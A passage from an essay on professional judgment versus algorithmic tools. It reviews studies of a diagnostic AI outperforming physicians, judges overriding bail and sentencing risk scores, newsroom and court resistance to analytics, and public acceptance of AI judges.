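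This weakens the step from premise 3 to the conclusion. The sciences may have needed trained judgment, but it does not follow that they needed a human to exercise it. In Galison's cases, trained people beat the algorithms of their day at sorting stellar spectra and reading seizures, and particle physicists found that they could not program a computer to classify certain tracks. These cases seemed to show that a human was needed, but the comparisons were with the rule-following programs and frequency analysis of the mid-twentieth century.

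A study published in *Science* in October 2026 gives a very different result. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reported that the company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, had outperformed general physicians on simulated cases. Instead of receiving all the facts at once, the system could ask for information, order tests and revise its working diagnosis, which are much of a diagnostician's skill. On 304 very hard cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*, it found the expected diagnosis 83 percent of the time. Physicians found it 36 percent of the time with textbooks and online references and 22 percent without them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80 percent and physicians scored 47 percent.

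After this result, nobody can defend the expert's authority in general by saying that machines lack the skill. The study compared the system with individual physicians, not teams of specialists, and did not measure patient outcomes. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, noted similar limits in a different *Science* study, whose models offered second-opinion diagnoses but did not make decisions in real time or manage patients (Science Media Centre, *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*). Further trials can address these limits, and Microsoft plans a study with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

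Accountability is a separate matter. The researchers could recognise mistakes because each simulated case came with an expected diagnosis. A court that jails Daniel has no such answer to consult. Even when the answer eventually comes to light, as when a hospital patient turns out to have a cancer that the system missed, a high score does not settle whether the company, the hospital or the doctor who accepted the diagnosis is responsible for the error. A physician can lose a licence and has colleagues who can demand an explanation, but a model can acquire diagnostic skill without any of these arrangements, so people have to build them. If the results hold up in hospitals, a doctor who overrides the system and turns out to be wrong will have to explain that decision too.

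## How judges, journalists and scientists treat algorithmic judgments

Christin, Rosenblat and boyd expected in their 2015 conference paper that judges would find it hard to depart from a risk score, even though they are usually free to do so. A number seems more scientific than an impression, so a judge who disagrees with one has to explain why. The researchers also warn that a score can act as an anchor, pulling a person's own estimate toward it. If a score puts a defendant's risk of missing court at 30 percent, a judge who would have guessed 10 percent might settle on 20 and still believe that she had made up her own mind.

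Officials may also override algorithms more often in one direction. The paper cites a report on juvenile justice in which overrides toward detention outnumbered those toward release. Fear of blame probably explains much of this. If an officer releases a boy against the form's advice and the boy commits a burglary, everyone can see the mistake, but a needless detention stays hidden, as it would in Daniel's case. So overrides, which are meant to help people the formula misjudges, may mostly protect officials.

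### The federal sentencing guidelines

Christin, Rosenblat and boyd also doubt that a formula can remove discretion, and they point to an earlier reform. Until the 1980s, federal judges had wide latitude in sentencing, and two judges could punish similar crimes very differently. Congress passed the Sentencing Reform Act in 1984 to make sentences more uniform. The resulting guidelines, in force from 1987, set out sentencing ranges in months in a table, with rows for the seriousness of the offence and columns for the defendant's criminal history. Judges had to stay within the range in most cases.

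But prosecutors still chose the charges. A prosecutor could largely determine which row of the sentencing table applied by offering a lesser charge in return for a guilty plea or threatening a more serious one. Discretion had moved from judges, who sentence in open court, to prosecutors, who negotiate pleas in private, and this made it harder to check. In 2005 the Supreme Court's *Booker* decision gave judges more discretion again by making the guidelines advisory, as *Datafication of Law* recounts.

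The parallel with risk scores is loose, because the guidelines bound judges for eighteen years, while a bail judge can set a score aside. But discretion can move in the same way wherever someone controls an input. For instance, the Public Safety Assessment takes account of the current offence, which police and prosecutors determine. In a later article in *Social Problems*, Brayne and Christin also found that predictive algorithms in policing and the courts moved discretion to less visible, and therefore less accountable, parts of the organisation.

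### Newsrooms and courtrooms

Christin's *Algorithms in practice* (2017), by contrast, reports that many professionals pay the tools little attention. Christin observed five newsrooms between 2011 and 2015, three in Paris and two in New York. From 2015, she also studied three American criminal courts and a French one. Her interviewees included journalists and their editors as well as judges, defence lawyers and probation officers.

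Managers in both fields liked to describe their organisations as modern and data-driven, but their staff did not always use the tools they were given. Christin calls this gap between intended and actual effects "decoupling". In the newsrooms, editorial managers ordered analytics software for every employee's computer, such as Chartbeat, which shows how many people are visiting each article and how long they stay. Some writers never opened it, and a few avoided it on principle. One told Christin that looking at the figures was "kind of stressful". Many judges and prosecutors also left their risk-assessment tools unused, according to Stanford News, and some doubted the tools' reliability because for-profit companies had made them.

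Christin sorts the ways staff limited the tools' influence into foot-dragging, gaming and open critique. The writers who left Chartbeat closed were foot-dragging. Gaming means manipulating the system to get the result one wants, as a probation officer might do by looking harder for mitigating factors when a score is one point over the threshold. A former prosecutor openly criticized a tool, complaining that its output "is only as good as the input" and that the input was controversial. Brayne and Christin later found foot-dragging among police and legal professionals too, along with "data obfuscation", or blurring the information that the software and managers rely on. They attribute these professionals' resentment to fears of losing skills and of closer surveillance by managers.

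Fieldwork of this kind can show how people resist a tool but gives little evidence of how often they do. Journalism also differs from the courts in that a traffic figure only describes how an article is doing, so a journalist can ignore it without overriding a recommendation. And a judge who says she ignores the score may be wrong, because it can anchor her judgment without her noticing.

### Why judges follow some scores and ignore others

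*Ghosting the Machine* (2023), based on interviews with 23 judges and other court officials in Pennsylvania, also found that judges overwhelmingly ignored the state's new risk tool for sentencing. Scores are probably harder to override in some courts than in others because the consequences of disagreeing with them differ.

In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied bail judges who received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not in others. In marginal cases, a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent. Albright finds this consistent with recommendations changing how risky certain decisions are for judges, since a judge who releases someone on the algorithm's advice can point to that advice if things go wrong. By the same reasoning, a tool has little influence on a judge if nobody will ask whether she looked at it.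 Requiring a supervisor's signature for every override, as Santa Clara's form does, gives a tool much more influence.

The same judges can be influenced by an algorithm's advice and still often override it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, examined 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic city. At the point where the algorithm's advice switched from release to detention, the release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points. Yet the judges overrode the advice in 18 percent of all cases, rejecting 12 percent of recommendations to release and 54 percent of recommendations to detain.

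In these figures, judges' overrides were split almost evenly between detention and release, which complicates the claim that overrides lean toward detention. Judges were far more likely to reject advice to detain than advice to release, but the algorithm recommended detention in only about 16 percent of cases. Overrides toward detention therefore made up about 10 percent of all cases, and overrides toward release about 9 percent. The pretrial officers who prepared the reports behaved more like the staff in the juvenile justice report. They could recommend an override with a supervisor's approval, and did so in about 8 percent of cases, nearly always for detention. The lean toward detention may therefore be stronger among staff who answer to a supervisor than among judges.

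### Whether overrides improve decisions

A high override rate would be good news if judges were catching the algorithm's mistakes. To find out, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 of every 100 defendants, they asked what would have happened had the court released the 80 with the lowest risk scores instead. In simplified notation, the effect of judge $j$'s overrides is

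$$\Delta_j = M_j - M_{\text{alg}}(r_j)$$

where $r_j$ is the share of defendants she releases, $M_j$ is the share of those who then miss court or are arrested again, and $M_{\text{alg}}(r_j)$ is the corresponding share under the algorithm. A positive result means that her overrides made the decisions less accurate. Fixing the release rate matters because otherwise a judge could look better than the algorithm simply by jailing more people.

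The judge will have detained some of those 80, however, so their outcomes are missing. Cases reached judges more or less at random, depending on who was on shift, so stricter and more lenient judges saw similar defendants. The researchers used the pattern across judges to estimate how the detained defendants would have behaved. The estimate depends on extrapolation, but several ways of extrapolating gave similar results.

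On average, overrides raised the rate of missed hearings and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent of all the judges would have done no worse by overriding at random. The study, published in *The Review of Economic Studies* in 2025, is probably the strongest evidence so far on whether judges' overrides help.

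The successful judges had about as many years of experience as the others and overrode the algorithm about as often for defendants who looked similar on the factors it used. They differed in how they used the rest of the file. Less successful judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicted little, and in a survey they put more importance on race. Successful judges said they looked at mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford to pay. After hearing about an unrelated defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the less successful judges also released fewer people over their next few work periods, by up to about 12 percentage points according to the graph in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024).

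This result is a problem for anyone who defends trained judgment. Some judges added something the algorithm lacked, but years on the bench didn't produce that skill. Angelova and colleagues suggest that courts might teach judges which extra facts to consider, though their evidence on what the better judges do is only tentative. Judges also had little information. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes, with the defendant on a video link. A judge in that court would be unlikely to learn that Daniel's notice had gone to his old address.

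Results for another tool, the Public Safety Assessment, are less favourable. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review the first randomised field trial of risk scores with real judges, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges who received the tool's recommendations followed them 70 percent of the time. Their decisions were no better or worse, on either kind of error, than those of judges without the tool. A further analysis of the trial found that following the recommendations alone would have led to worse decisions than the judges made, because the tool recommended cash bail too readily.

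The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Angelova and colleagues fixed the release rate to remove differences in strictness, so they tested how well the algorithm ranked defendants. The analysis of the trial evaluated the actual recommendations, including how strict they were. An algorithm could therefore rank defendants better than most judges and still give poor advice if officials set the threshold for detention or cash bail too low.

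Judges sometimes override an algorithm for reasons other than better prediction. The law in the mid-Atlantic city allowed bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, but a sentencing judge may also consider how much punishment a person deserves. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that in Virginia, a defendant's age, marital status and employment predicted whether judges would be more lenient than the sentencing tool advised. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence, although young people reoffend more, so judges' leniency toward young defendants may be deliberate. Black defendants, however, got longer sentences than the advice implied, which no such principle can justify. The tool's influence in Virginia declined over time, contrary to the common fear that judges will come to rely on a machine.

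Doctors appear more willing to accept algorithmic advice. In the 2026 study *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians' first diagnosis from images differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They adopted the AI's answer in 79 percent of those cases, and 96 percent of the adopted diagnoses were correct. When they rejected it, their final diagnosis was correct 32 percent of the time. Professors of ear medicine rejected the advice more often than residents did, but they were right in only 11 of their 26 rejections.

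The AI in that test was mostly right, so accepting its advice usually led to a correct diagnosis. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* also examined the 51 of 140 simulated consultations in which the advice was wrong. Physicians gave the AI's mistaken diagnosis in 29 of the 51, or 57 percent. Physicians who could not see the AI's suggestions made the matching mistake in 40 percent of comparable consultations. The difference could be due to chance, but physicians clearly did not reliably reject bad advice when they saw it.

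### Radiology and prehistoric archaeology

Counting overrides works only when someone can say what the right answer was. For *Trained Judgements*, Anichini and Kotras (2024) observed and interviewed people working with AI in France in radiology and prehistoric archaeology, two fields where specialists may dispute the categories themselves. The article cites Christin's essay, and its title refers to trained judgment, the third of Daston and Galison's ideals. It appeared online in August 2024 and in print in May 2026.

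In radiology, the detection tools' built-in line between normal and abnormal bodies conflicted with medical practice. *Invisible to Machines* (Anichini, Natali and Cabitza, 2024), a related study, also examined how two such tools fitted radiologists' work. Radiologists judge an anomaly partly from experience and from what they know of the patient, which the software does not process. For example, a mark on the lung that would be alarming in one patient might be a harmless old scar in another. Rudolf Grashey faced much the same problem with his X-ray atlases.

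The archaeologists' tool predicted how people had occupied a prehistoric site, but specialists disagreed about what knowledge such a prediction needed. A biopsy can sometimes settle a radiologist's doubts about a prediction, but archaeologists may never get an equally clear answer about a prehistoric settlement.

Both groups nevertheless found uses for AI. Radiologists valued it when it resolved an uncertainty without forcing every case into "normal" or "abnormal". Archaeologists valued it when it brought in scientific data from outside their field, suggested new clues and made them rethink their own methods. Anichini and Kotras conclude that objectivity emerges from how people use a tool in a particular setting and is not a fixed property of the tool. This describes well how professionals come to call a tool objective, but it is less convincing as an account of accuracy, because a detector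 that suits a department's habits can still miss tumours.

### What Swiss students would permit in court

Public acceptance also matters, because courts need people to regard their decisions as legitimate. In *Heartless Rulez!*, Schenk (2025) tested whether mechanical objectivity makes people more willing to let an AI decide criminal cases. In the study, 793 students at the universities of Zurich and Lucerne read short descriptions of an AI that decides, without human intervention, whether to convict someone of an assault that caused minor injury.

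The descriptions varied in whether the AI always reached the same decision when the events were the same, and whether it could empathise with the accused and the victim. Most students rated all four combinations, for a total of 3,007 ratings. They used a five-point scale to say whether it was right for the AI to decide.

Consistency raised the rating by 0.26 points and empathy by 0.45. If the two effects add up, students would rate an inconsistent but empathetic AI about 0.2 points higher than a consistent AI without empathy. Empathy mattered nearly twice as much to students who strongly valued their relationships with other people as to those who valued them relatively little. An interest in technology made students somewhat more accepting of the AI overall, but did not make consistency significantly more important to them.

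These effects are modest, and the students were judging an imaginary machine in a country where trust in the courts is high. A defendant who expects a judge to be prejudiced might care much more about consistency. Still, advocates of risk scores usually promise consistency, and these students found it less persuasive than empathy. Schenk argues that current AI has no capacity for empathy, so improving the formula would not provide it.
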